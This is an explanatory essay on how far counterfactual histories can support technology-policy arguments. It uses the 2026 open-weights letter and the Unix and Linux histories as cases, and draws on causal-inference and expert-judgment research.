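# How reliable are counterfactual histories as arguments in technology policy?

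## The argument from what would never have happened

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Its "if" clause is called the antecedent. In "if the early web had run on proprietary software, online shops would have come years later", the antecedent is that the early web ran on proprietary software. Historians use counterfactuals to weigh causes, and courts use them to assess damages. In technology policy, people usually use them to defend a rule or practice. Advocates of openness, for example, argue that a valued technology exists only because code, data or patents were open, so governments should protect openness now. Defenders of patents and trade secrets use the same form of argument when they say that nobody would have paid for the research without exclusive rights.

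### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026 a group of 25 companies and organisations published an open letter about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the 1980s, when, the signatories write, the pioneers of open-source software (code that anyone may read, change and pass on) challenged a prevailing belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the largest technology companies, the US military and federal science agencies all depend on it. The signatories credit it with lowering costs and creating a shared stock of knowledge on which generations of American engineers built. They then write that the United States "now faces a similar choice with artificial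 intelligence".

They wanted Washington to provide computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, training one model on another's outputs, with misappropriation.

The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing at launch, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario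 Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, but he did not address the letter's historical argument.

The timing explains some of the letter's urgency. A week earlier, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best American ones, and policymakers in Washington had raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The signatories did not mention China, as Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Many of them also had money at stake. Axios pointed out that Nvidia gains from every new model that creates demand for its chips. The number of signatures is therefore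 poor evidence for the historical argument, though the argument may still be right.

No general ban followed. In August the Trump administration reportedly exempted American open-weight models from its new guidelines for reviewing frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). As of mid-October it had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models either (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The lobbying continues. On 2 December Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had made a new appeal to lawmakers.

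The signatories do not write in the letter that the internet would never have existed without open source. They describe what happened and call the present choice similar. But the 1980s give a policymaker a reason to act only if the other choice would have turned out worse. That is a counterfactual, and the signatories do not say how much worse. At least one journalist inferred that the other choice would have been a mistake. Lichtenberg's (2026) headline, which begins *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, includes the phrase "the mistake that software narrowly avoided in the 1980s".

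### The explicit form

Nathan Benaich and Alex Chalmers made this argument explicitly in *The case for open source AI*, an essay published in February 2024 by Air Street Press, the publishing arm of the venture firm Air Street Capital. The essay opens in an imaginary 2024 in which AT&T and AOL share control of the internet. AOL still runs at dial-up speed, Yahoo indexes only the pages that the two companies approve, and Amazon is an online bookshop. Benaich and Chalmers concede that this may seem absurd, but they argue that the open internet was not inevitable, since the telecoms industry lobbied for proprietary alternatives in the 1990s and Microsoft fought to establish its own expensive web server. They then find it "hard to imagine" that any of the past decade's major AI breakthroughs would have occurred and spread without open source. They write that AI would have "frozen to death" after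 the Dartmouth summer workshop, which they date to the 1960s (it was held in 1956).

*Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, from the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says flatly that ChatGPT "would not be possible without open-source software" and calls today's digital ecosystem "unimaginable" without it. But how hard something is to imagine depends on who is imagining it. People who have spent their working lives with Linux would struggle to picture computing without it even if a close equivalent had been six months away.

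### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The outcome would not have occurred without the policy or practice.
2. Openness did the work, and not something that came with it, such as public money or cheap hardware.
3. The same holds for the technology now in dispute.

Therefore governments should protect openness in the present case.

Advocates write mostly about the outcome, which is rarely in doubt. Linux, for example, does run much of the internet. They need to show that the outcome depended on openness. A long list of successful open projects does not show this, because the list would look the same whether or not closed projects could have taken their place.

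The effects of openness are hard to separate from those of the money and other support that came with it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open software as an apparent gift economy that sponsorships, employment arrangements and private and public subsidies often support. The signatories of the July letter themselves want computing power and shared datasets as well as freedom from restriction. David Siegel, co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, told much the same history of the 1980s three weeks before the letter. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026), he calls for public computing grants and recalls that government, companies and nonprofits "once invested in open software". If that money was necessary, openness alone did not produce the earlier result, and a law that protects openness without supplying the money may not reproduce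 it.

The inference from old software to new models is also disputable. Lawfare published the objection that so-called open models are much less open than open-source software, and Siegel grants that developers who release weights usually withhold the training code and data.

Benaich and Chalmers have a fallback argument that depends less on history. They hold that anyone who wants to fundamentally change how people develop and use technology bears the burden of proof. Under that rule, a restriction fails unless its supporters make their case, however weak the story about AT&T and AOL may be. But then the story only illustrates a conclusion that depends on the rule.

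### What exactly was open

Openness means letting outsiders use, study or build on something without case-by-case permission. The "something" can be any of the following:

- Code. Anyone may read, change and redistribute the source code of the Linux operating system.
- Patents. In 1956 a US antitrust settlement obliged the Bell telephone companies to license their existing patents, most of them free of charge.
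- Data. The publicly funded Human Genome Project put its DNA sequences online for everyone.
- Standards. The Model Context Protocol, which began at Anthropic, is a published convention that lets any application reach any tool or data source, as O'Reilly's *Why open source matters for AI* explains.
- Publications. The paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, gave enough detail for other researchers to build many variants.
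- Model weights. Moonshot offers Kimi K3 for download.

One release can combine several of these. When Google published the language model BERT in 2018, it released the paper, the code and the trained weights together, so we can't tell from BERT's success which of the three mattered. Writers also switch from one kind to another within an argument. Benaich and Chalmers start by imagining an internet without open standards and bring up open server code afterwards, yet downes.ca's notice of *The case for open source AI* (2024) summarizes this as "the web without open source". Evidence that an open standard mattered to the web is not evidence about open code, and even less about model weights.

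### Never, later, less, or elsewhere

"Without openness we would not have this" can mean four things. It can mean that the outcome would never have happened (a necessity claim), that it would have come later (a delay claim), or that there would have been less of it (a reduction claim). It can also mean that the outcome would have come from a different country or company, or through a different design.

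An invented case shows why the choice matters. In 1995 a public laboratory writes and publicly releases the code for a program that plots fuel-saving routes for cargo ships. Over the next 30 years the program saves shipping lines $100 million a year, or $3 billion in all. The laboratory spends $30 million a year, or $900 million, on documenting the code and fixing faults for outside users. Legislators must now decide whether to pay for releasing and supporting the laboratory's next program in the same way, and they expect the same costs and benefits.

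| Claim | Without the open release | Savings lost over 30 years | Policy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No such program ever appears | $3 billion | Pay for the release |
| Delay | A company supplies an equally good program to every line three years later | $300 million | Save the money, unless the next program is urgent |
| Reduction | A company sells one at a price that small lines cannot afford, and 40 percent of the savings never arrive | $1.2 billion | Pay for the release, or subsidise licences for small lines if that costs less |
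| Elsewhere or in another form | A foreign institute releases a similar program in the same year | Close to nothing for the world | Pay only if having the work done at home is worth $900 million |

The observed history is the same in all four rows. A speech about the $3 billion that shipping lines saved would be accurate in every row but would justify the spending in at most two.

Speakers move between these claims without saying so. Benaich and Chalmers claim that AI would have frozen, then cite a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist. This claim about cost assumes that firms could still get the software, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field would have died. The open-source pioneers opposed a necessity claim made in favor of secrecy, that software would advance only under proprietary control.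 Siegel held this belief in the 1980s and gave it up after two years of argument with Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement. The later success of open code refutes the belief, but it does not establish that software could have advanced only if code was open.

People who evaluate innovation subsidies met the same ambiguity and named each variant. *Measuring the Effects of Public Support Schemes on Firms' Innovation Activities* (Falk, 2006) distinguishes project additionality, where a firm would cancel its project without public money, from acceleration additionality, where the money speeds the project up, and scale additionality, where it makes the project larger. These match the necessity, delay and reduction claims. Falk adds that firms that don't get support often adjust the size of the project rather than make an all-or-nothing decision, which suggests that reduction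 claims deserve at least as much attention as necessity claims. To check hypothetical answers, Falk used a survey of some 1,200 Austrian firms about their innovation projects and public support, and compared what firms said they would do without support with the changes that firms reported after an actual refusal.

British evaluators use the word deadweight for the share of an outcome that would have happened anyway. *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009), from the UK Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, gathered figures from more than 280 evaluations of economic development and regeneration schemes. Mean deadweight was 39.5 percent in the estimates for smaller areas and 43 percent in those for whole regions, and individual estimates ranged from zero to 98 percent. The averages do not carry over to internet protocols, which differ greatly from business support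 and building projects. The range is more instructive, because a necessity claim implies that deadweight was zero, the bottom of that wide range. The study separately counts displacement, the output that a scheme's beneficiaries gain while others in the same area lose it. An advocate who credits openness with a whole industry needs a similar deduction for the closed products that the open ones displaced.

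### One history, two possible outcomes

Refused applicants gave Falk something to compare with. The history of the internet offers no such group, and the statistician Paul Holland explained why this is a problem of principle. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a case u that can receive either a treatment t or an alternative c. Two possible outcomes belong to the case: Y<sub>t</sub>(u) if it receives the treatment and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) if it does not. The effect of the treatment is the difference between them,

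Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course, we can observe the child's test score at the end, but not the score the same child would have earned on the standard course. Even when someone flicks a light switch and a dark room lights up, we are confident that the switch made the difference because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. We would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering on and off all evening.

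We know how the software industry has developed since 1980 as open code spread, but we have no record of how it would have developed without that spread. Siegel ends by saying of open software that "we have run this experiment before" and know how it turns out, but that experiment had no control.

Advocates tend to skip Holland's further point that an effect is always relative to a stated alternative. The condition "without open source" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what would have replaced it. Benaich and Chalmers choose a duopoly of AT&T and AOL. They could also have chosen a dozen competing software vendors or a network built and run by governments. The value of openness differs with each alternative, even though the real past is the same.

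Holland saw two ways around the problem, both of which rely on assumptions that usually cannot be tested. The first is to assume sameness, as an engineer does when trusting a machine to behave today as it did yesterday. Predicting the prospects of AI from the software of the 1980s requires a bolder assumption of this kind. The second is to estimate the average effect over many cases, rather than the effect in a single case, by comparing cases that received the treatment with cases that did not. This comparison works only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

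Selection bias is a false effect that appears because the groups being compared differed from the start. In Falk's example, firms with innovation subsidies outperform firms without them, but part of the gap may only reflect which kinds of firm enter the schemes. A natural experiment is a real event that exposed some cases to a change and not others, for reasons unrelated to how promising they were, so researchers can compare the two groups. A court order that opened one company's patents but left similar patents elsewhere alone would be close to a natural experiment, provided the court had not picked the company for the value of its inventions.

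There is only one internet, so studies of this kind use smaller units, such as single genes, patents or software projects, and estimate the average effect of openness across them. Even if that average is small, openness may have been decisive in one case out of a thousand. A large average also doesn't show that the particular technology an advocate cites needed openness to arrive on time.

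## Rules for judging a what-if claim, and how well experts apply them

Many historians would refuse to discuss what software would have been like without open code. E. H. Carr, the British historian of the Soviet Union, called counterfactuals "parlour games". The economic historian M. M. Postan wrote that "the might-have beens of history are not a profitable subject of discussion", and E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, also dismissed them, more crudely. *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) breaks Carr's complaint into three parts: historians pick the turning point arbitrarily, they have to imagine most of what follows, and they tend to imagine whatever suits their own interpretation or politics. All three objections apply to the 2024 of AT&T and AOL that Benaich and Chalmers invented.

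The usual reply is that anyone who explains the past already makes what-if claims. Saying that one thing caused another normally means that the second would probably have been different without the first. The sociologist Max Weber argued in 1905 that we find real causal connections by constructing unreal ones. Robert Fogel, who calculated how the American economy would have grown without railroads, wanted historians to state their hidden counterfactuals openly and derive them from explicit models. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, observed that political scientists routinely test a cause by imagining a case without it, so he treats a dispute about which cause mattered more as a dispute about which imagined case is more plausible. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, points out that Carr also relied on a counterfactual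 when he held that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, since this implies that Soviet socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

Levy notes an exception for claims that a cause was sufficient for an outcome. Such claims do not imply anything about what would have happened without that cause, because another cause might also have been sufficient. The success of open code therefore cannot by itself support a claim that open code was necessary.

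### Six criteria and the case of Unix

In 1996 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for separating useful counterfactuals from idle ones: clarity, cotenability, the minimal-rewrite rule, consistency with theory, consistency with statistics, and testable implications. A familiar claim from the history of software that begins "had AT&T been free to sell Unix as a product in the 1970s" shows how they work.

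Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing Unix, an operating system (the software that manages a computer's basic functions), in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, which then dominated American telephone service. In 1949 the US government had sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric. The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and, with a few exceptions such as government work, stay out of any business other than regulated communications. Its lawyers took this to rule out selling software as an ordinary commercial product, so AT&T licensed Unix to universities for a nominal fee, with the source code but without support. University programmers repaired and extended the code, and those at the University of California, Berkeley, issued their own version, which helped to spread the internet's protocols in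 the 1980s. AT&T could not enter the computer business freely until its telephone system was broken up in 1984.

The settlement led to cheap access to Unix source code for licensed institutions. Unix was not strictly open, because each university needed a licence from AT&T and could not pass the code to anyone who lacked one. Advocates often conclude that a legal accident opened Unix, and that without it we would have no Linux, which Linus Torvalds modelled on Unix. Their counterfactual is about losing cheap, licensed access to the code.

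Clarity requires stating exactly what changed, exactly what resulted, and how the change led to the result. "Free to sell" could refer to three different pasts, in which the government never sued in 1949, the settlement contained no limits on AT&T's business, or AT&T's lawyers read those limits less cautiously. Deleting the whole settlement would also remove the duty to license patents, whose effect on later inventions economists have measured separately. Levy makes a similar point about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Austria-Hungary might have reacted differently to a shot that missed the archduke and killed his wife than to no shot at all. The outcome must be just as exact, since "no Linux", "no free system of any kind by 1995" and "more expensive software for universities" are three separate claims. But every added detail makes the imagined history less probable,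 so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

Cotenability requires the imagined change to be consistent with everything else the argument assumes. Lebow's example is the claim that Richard Nixon would have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 if he had won the 1960 election. The hawkishness that makes the air strike plausible would also have led Nixon to send American forces into the failing Bay of Pigs invasion a year earlier. If those forces had overthrown Castro, the Soviet Union would have had no ally in Cuba to arm.

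The Unix claim has a similar weakness, because it assumes that Bell Labs still writes Unix. AT&T accepted limits on its business in exchange for keeping Western Electric. Without those limits, the government might have insisted on a break-up, and a smaller AT&T might not have paid for so large a laboratory. Alternatively, an AT&T that sold computers might have had Thompson and Ritchie work on what its customers wanted. In either case, there might have been no Unix to sell. Advocates can answer this only by explaining why Unix would have appeared anyway.

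Under the minimal-rewrite rule, which goes back to Weber, a what-if claim should change as little of the known past as possible. Near misses fit this rule best. For example, a few ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, and the plot against Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed. Levy explains that changes to an economic or political system fit poorly because whatever caused them would have altered much else as well.

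A version of the Unix claim that removes the 1956 settlement is therefore poor, because the two histories would have had more than a decade to diverge before Thompson and Ritchie started work. A better version would begin in the mid-1970s, with AT&T's lawyers reading the settlement more boldly. Even this change is larger than it looks, because Levy does not count an option as a minimal rewrite if the people in charge passed it over because they expected its drawbacks to outweigh its benefits. AT&T had good reason to be careful, as the government brought a new antitrust suit against it in 1974. The broader antecedent "without open source" is far weaker, because no near miss would have removed open source from history.

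A what-if claim is consistent with theory if the step from the antecedent to the outcome rests on generalizations that hold in other cases. The Unix claim rests on the generalization that a company free to sell software will charge what customers can pay and keep the source code to itself. But a profit-seeking company may also give universities a steep discount, because students who learn its product will later ask their employers to buy it. The same economic theory therefore fits a history in which universities still get Unix cheaply.

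The philosopher Jon Elster found a dilemma in this reliance on theory. The theory must be strong enough to yield a definite conclusion, but a theory that strong may rule out the antecedent. Fogel had suggested that Americans without railroads would have developed the motor car sooner, and Elster objected that people with the technology to build cars could have built railroads too. In the Unix case, a theory of regulated monopolies good enough to predict what AT&T would have charged might well also explain why no US government of the period would have let the telephone company into the computer business. The antecedent would then be impossible. A looser theory would allow the antecedent but could not reliably predict the price.

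Tetlock and Belkin also ask that a counterfactual fit well-established statistical generalizations. For Unix, the relevant statistic would be how often companies that were free to sell software in the 1970s withheld their source code from universities. Individual cases conflict. IBM was free to sell software and charged separately for some of it from 1969, but it kept supplying source code for many of its systems until the early 1980s. AT&T raised its prices once it was free to compete. Levy does not require statistics, because historians seldom have them, and accepts other evidence, such as documents that record what decision-makers intended. A memo in which AT&T managers discussed what to charge universities would be stronger evidence than analogies.

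The rule of testable implications requires the reasoning behind a counterfactual to also yield predictions that someone can check in the real world. If the limits on AT&T's business kept Unix accessible, AT&T should have tightened its terms only when those limits ended. But it began tightening them in 1979, when its licence for the seventh edition of Unix barred universities from teaching with the source code. The settlement was still in force, so something else must also have influenced AT&T's terms. The computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum responded by writing a small replacement called Minix for teaching, and Torvalds was using Minix when he began Linux in 1991.

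Minix also bears on a test that later writers added to the list, which is whether events after an imagined change might have brought history back to its old course. Levy calls such events redirecting counterfactuals and cites McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, on the 1965 Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku. Many people thought the attack had caused the United States to escalate the war, but Bundy said Pleikus were like streetcars, and anyone who missed one could expect another soon. Similarly, if AT&T had closed Unix in 1975, somebody might have written a Minix ten years sooner.

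The most defensible version of the Unix claim is that if AT&T had been able to sell Unix, universities in the late 1970s would probably have paid more for it and seen less of its code. To argue that Linux would not have existed, an advocate must also rule out every replacement that programmers might have written over the following 15 years.

### How strict the rules should be

Some writers would narrow the choice of antecedents further. Niall Ferguson, who edited *Virtual History*, admits only alternatives that surviving records show people at the time considered. Under this rule, a historian could discuss the sale of Unix only after finding evidence that somebody at AT&T had considered it. Geoffrey Hawthorn, in *Plausible Worlds* (1991), wanted historians to stay with the possible world closest to the actual one and not to imagine decisions so out of character that the people making them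 would no longer be the same agents.

Lebow objects that this rule would exclude accidents, illnesses, impulsive acts and the choices of everyone who left no papers. Ferguson himself broke it in *The Pity of War*, where he argued that a larger German army might have averted the First World War, although he conceded that the extra military spending was politically impossible in 1913. Virmajoki (2024), in *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals*, adds that what people once thought plausible is a poor guide to what was possible. At the end of the nineteenth century, for example, few people expected the revolution in physics that followed. The rule therefore suits government decisions, which leave drafts and minutes behind, much better than it suits inventions, which most contemporaries have not thought of.

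Lebow also finds much of Tetlock and Belkin's list too strict, because political scientists have no generally accepted laws from which to derive a counterfactual. The most believable turning points, such as assassinations, undelivered messages and changes of travel plan, are chance events that no theory of politics covers. Lebow proposes eight criteria instead. He keeps clarity, cotenability and, where possible, minimal rewrites, but writers need only name the theories they rely on. They must also consider what else the imagined change would have disturbed and what might have undone its effects. Lebow admits that these rules can weed out poor counterfactuals but cannot prove that a good one is true.

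This leniency suits the uses Lebow cares about most, such as making scholars notice how easily events could have gone another way. But someone who cites the history of Unix to support a law is using the counterfactual as evidence. Lebow accepts that validation matters when the aim is to test a proposition, and a claim about what a policy achieved is such a proposition.

Virmajoki thinks the whole debate has concentrated on the easier half of the problem. Historians can stipulate the antecedent, as a change to one fact that affects the outcome only through that fact, without explaining how it could have come about. If we push a barometer's needle down with a finger and no storm follows, we learn that the needle does not cause storms, however rarely anyone does such a thing. It is harder to trace what happens next, because that takes generalizations about how people and institutions behave,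 and each change has several effects, which have further effects. Virmajoki regards some cases as easy, such as telling that one scientific article influenced another by reading the second. It is much harder to say how physics would have developed without Einstein's theory and the 1919 eclipse observations that made it famous, because the answer depends on how scientists come to accept theories at all.

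The Unix case supports this. We can stipulate in one sentence that the limits on AT&T's business did not cover software, but we then have to work out what AT&T would have charged, whether Berkeley would have paid, and what Berkeley's programmers would have written if it had not. Stipulating the change also does not solve the cotenability problem, because the change is surgical only if the government would have signed a settlement that left software unrestricted but was otherwise the same.

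### Why long chains are weak

Claims about the fate of an industry usually need several steps. Suppose an advocate thinks each step in the table has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The percentages are invented.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T puts Unix on the market as a product | 80% | 80% |
| It prices most universities out of the source code | 80% | 64% |
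| Berkeley does not produce a version of its own | 80% | 51% |
| Nobody writes a free equivalent by 1995 | 80% | 41% |
| Online business develops years later as a result | 80% | 33% |

The final figure is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.33. An advocate who gives every step an 80 percent chance should therefore think the sequence is about twice as likely to break somewhere as to hold. We can multiply the figures only because each is the chance of a step given the earlier steps. The 80 percent in the third row, for example, is the chance that Berkeley produces no version of Unix in a world where AT&T has already priced most universities out, not in the world we know.

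Lebow makes the same calculation for a deliberately far-fetched story in which Mozart lives to 65, changes the course of European art and so prevents both world wars. If each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance, the whole story has a chance of about 3 percent. A longer gap between antecedent and outcome also makes a counterfactual less reliable, because unrelated events have more chances to intervene. Levy therefore trusts short-range counterfactuals more and wants writers to admit much greater uncertainty about long-range ones.

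The 33 percent is the chance of one particular sequence. Online business might have developed late for some other reason, so the total chance of a delay is higher. A low figure also doesn't show that the actual history was inevitable. Lebow points out that any specific alternative is improbable because there are so many, and that writers should say whether they mean one particular world or any world that differs in some respect from ours. Advocates can also make a claim with fewer steps. The claim that AT&T would have priced most universities out of the source code needs only two and has a 64 percent chance. Even the full sequence might justify an inexpensive precaution against a one-in-three chance of a large loss, but an advocate who argues this way is describing a risk and can no longer say flatly what would have happened. The same multiplication applies to the argument for patents that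 without exclusive rights investors would have stayed away, no rival would have found other funding, and patients would have gone without a drug.

### How experts judge what might have been

The rules help only if people apply them as strictly to what-if claims they like as to those they dislike, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do.

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group wasn't told how the war ended, and each of the other groups was told one of four possible endings. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. Each group that had been told an ending judged it more likely than the uninformed group did, even when the ending was false. Lebow describes how this hindsight bias affects historians. As they trace the path that seems to have led to a known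 result, they become less sensitive to other paths and other results. The bias favors claims that openness was necessary, because we know the route by which Linux and the web arrived and can easily take it for the only one.

Experts' theories and politics also affect which counterfactuals they accept. In a study published in 1999, Tetlock asked specialists in world politics to judge what-if claims about episodes in their own fields. They tended to accept claims that suited their worldview and reject those that did not. Conservatives, for example, were less ready than liberals to believe that the Soviet Union would have become milder if the Communist Party had removed Stalin early on. A much larger study Tetlock published in 2005 collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the larger study confirmed both hindsight bias and self-serving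 counterfactual reasoning, and found that the experts had difficulty beating even simple statistical models.

The studies tested specialists in politics, not engineers or technology lobbyists. But there is no obvious reason why people who have built a career or a company on open code, or on patents, would judge their own founding stories more neutrally. If such people find a counterfactual convincing, that is weak evidence for it unless people with opposite interests agree.

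Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, tested whether experts could be made to take alternatives more seriously. They divided foreign policy experts into three groups and asked each how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. One group got only the question. Another also got three junctures at which the crisis might have gone differently, and the third got those junctures along with three arguments for why each different turn was plausible. The more of this material the experts received, the less inevitable they judged the actual course to have been. Their answers also depended on which of two logically equivalent questions they were asked. They saw more room for other outcomes when asked when the violent alternatives had become impossible than when asked when a peaceful resolution had become inevitable.

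Experts' judgments varied with their cognitive style. Those who most valued general theories and tidy explanations were the most dismissive of claims that history could easily have gone another way. Lebow reports that they were also the quickest to cite later developments that would have put events back on course. But Tetlock found in the 2005 book that flexible thinkers were more easily swayed by lists of detailed scenarios.

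Unpacking can correct hindsight bias, but it can also overcorrect. Listing the ways something could have happened does not make it more likely, so experts who raise their estimate after reading the list were wrong either before or after. Lebow acknowledges that the method reduces hindsight bias by using another bias, people's tendency to overrate scenarios they can picture vividly. In an earlier experiment by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues, people who read possible life stories of former therapy patients judged those outcomes more likely than people who had not read them, and the effect remained after they learned that the stories were hypothetical. Similarly, a detailed description of an internet run by AT&T and AOL may remind readers that the open internet was not inevitable, but it may also make that particular alternative seem more likely than it was.

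Nobody can check a historical counterfactual against the truth, so Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, asked instead how much it would change an expert's forecasts. They interviewed 15 specialists on US-Chinese relations, sorted opinion into four schools and estimated how probable each school would consider five possible futures. They then revised the estimates for four hypothetical changes to the past that the specialists had described as important. For the school most worried about China, supposing that Taiwan had put more effort into its defence lowered the estimated chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years from 39 to 32 percent. Almost all the shifts in the estimates fell within the margin of error, and no likely future became unlikely.

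This was a pilot, and the researchers inferred the probabilities from their own reading of what the experts believed. Their question would still be useful in technology policy. If someone says that the history of Unix shows why governments must protect open-weight models, we can ask how much they would change their forecast for those models if they learned that AT&T had sold Unix from the start. If they would hardly change it, they are persuaded by something other than the history.

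### Scoring counterfactuals in simulated worlds

Researchers can check a what-if claim about a simulation by changing one thing and running the same world again. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS (Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings). Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA* gave July 2018 as the planned start. Hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, and the organisers scored their answers. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes how Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers took part with some of the most accurate forecasters from an earlier IARPA tournament.

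There is little public evidence of how well they did. IARPA reports that the programme helped analysts to answer correctly how history would have differed if someone had acted differently on a given date, but it gives no scores. Scoblic and colleagues write that research in simulated worlds reinforced an earlier finding from real forecasting, that the best forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. This means that events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Scoblic and colleagues also give no figures for the simulations, and one of the three, Tetlock, took part in FOCUS, so this is not an outside assessment.

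*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a benchmark for AI models, provides more detailed numbers. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight. Forecasters read a report on the state of the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen later. To create a counterfactual, the researchers copy the saved game, change either a civilization's form of government or the gold in its treasury, and play on, so the outcome of each branch is known. So far they have tried only those two changes, and they describe this part of the work as a demonstration.

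Their main results are for ordinary forecasts, with no change made to the game, but they bear on the warning about distant outcomes. Yes-or-no forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Nine AI models averaged 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210, so at the longer ranges they did slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. For questions that asked for a number, such as how many cities a civilization would have, the average error was almost five times as large at 210 turns as at 30. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1, which newer systems have since overtaken.

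Lee and colleagues also gave 24 of the numerical questions to ten people. Their combined forecasts were about as accurate as giving every possible answer the same probability. Ten people are too few to show how well humans do in general. Freeciv has fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents that follow a script, so the researchers caution that skill at the game may not carry over to a world in which rivals adapt to one another.

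## Whether someone else would have done it

A substitute is another person, product or route that would have produced much the same outcome. Canals, for example, might have carried much of the freight that went by rail, and people were using a program called Gopher to browse documents on the internet before most of them had heard of the Web. One adequate substitute refutes a necessity claim, because the outcome would have happened anyway. A delay claim can still be true if the substitute would have arrived years later, and a reduction claim can still be true if it would have cost more or worked less well.

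### Linux and 386BSD

Linus Torvalds gave evidence against the claim that without Linux there would be no modern internet. In a 1993 interview with the electronic magazine Meta, he said that Linux "would probably never had happened" if 386BSD had been available when he started. 386BSD was a free version of Berkeley's Unix that William and Lynn Jolitz had written for personal computers with Intel's 386 processor.

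Torvalds began work on Linux in the summer of 1991 and announced it that October. By the time the Jolitzes released 386BSD in 1992, Linux worked so well that Torvalds never thought of switching. A counterfactual in which the Jolitzes finished a year earlier satisfies the minimal-rewrite rule better than most. And if Torvalds had spent 1991 on something else, owners of personal computers would still have had a free Unix in 1992.

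If 386BSD had taken Linux's place, it might have been a worse system. Torvalds thought that long gaps between releases had hurt 386BSD because volunteers kept duplicating each other's work, and he believed it had three incompatible drivers for the keyboard and screen. AT&T's Unix subsidiary also sued over the Berkeley code in 1992, and the case lasted until 1994. By late 1993, according to *The Early Free Unixes*, by the programmer Eric Raymond, Linux could compete with many commercial versions of Unix on stability and ran far more software. But 386BSD might have been stronger without Linux, because some of the volunteers who improved Linux would have worked on 386BSD instead. Even with Linux available, other programmers had turned 386BSD into two actively developed systems, FreeBSD and NetBSD, by November 1993.

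The order of events also weakens the claim. Torvalds told Meta that his project would never have got started without internet access, so the internet of 1991 cannot have depended on Linux. At most, Linux made the later commercial internet cheaper or quicker to build.

None of this shows that open code was unnecessary, because 386BSD was open code too. Torvalds also relied on the free compiler and other tools from Richard Stallman's GNU project. Someone who wants to show that the internet could have done without open code needs to name a closed substitute. Companies were already selling some candidates for personal computers, including Unix and a similar system called Coherent. Those products cost money and did not let customers change the code, so a reduction claim about open code could still be true even though the necessity claim about Linux fails.

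### How often two people invent the same thing

Several teams were working on a free Unix for personal computers. That may have been unusual, though sociologists have argued for a century that it is typical. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). They searched histories of science, so most of their entries are scientific findings, not products, and they generally followed the historians in deciding whether two people had made the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had made such different contributions. But they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, which Kant proposed in 1755 and Laplace proposed in more scientific detail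 in 1796.

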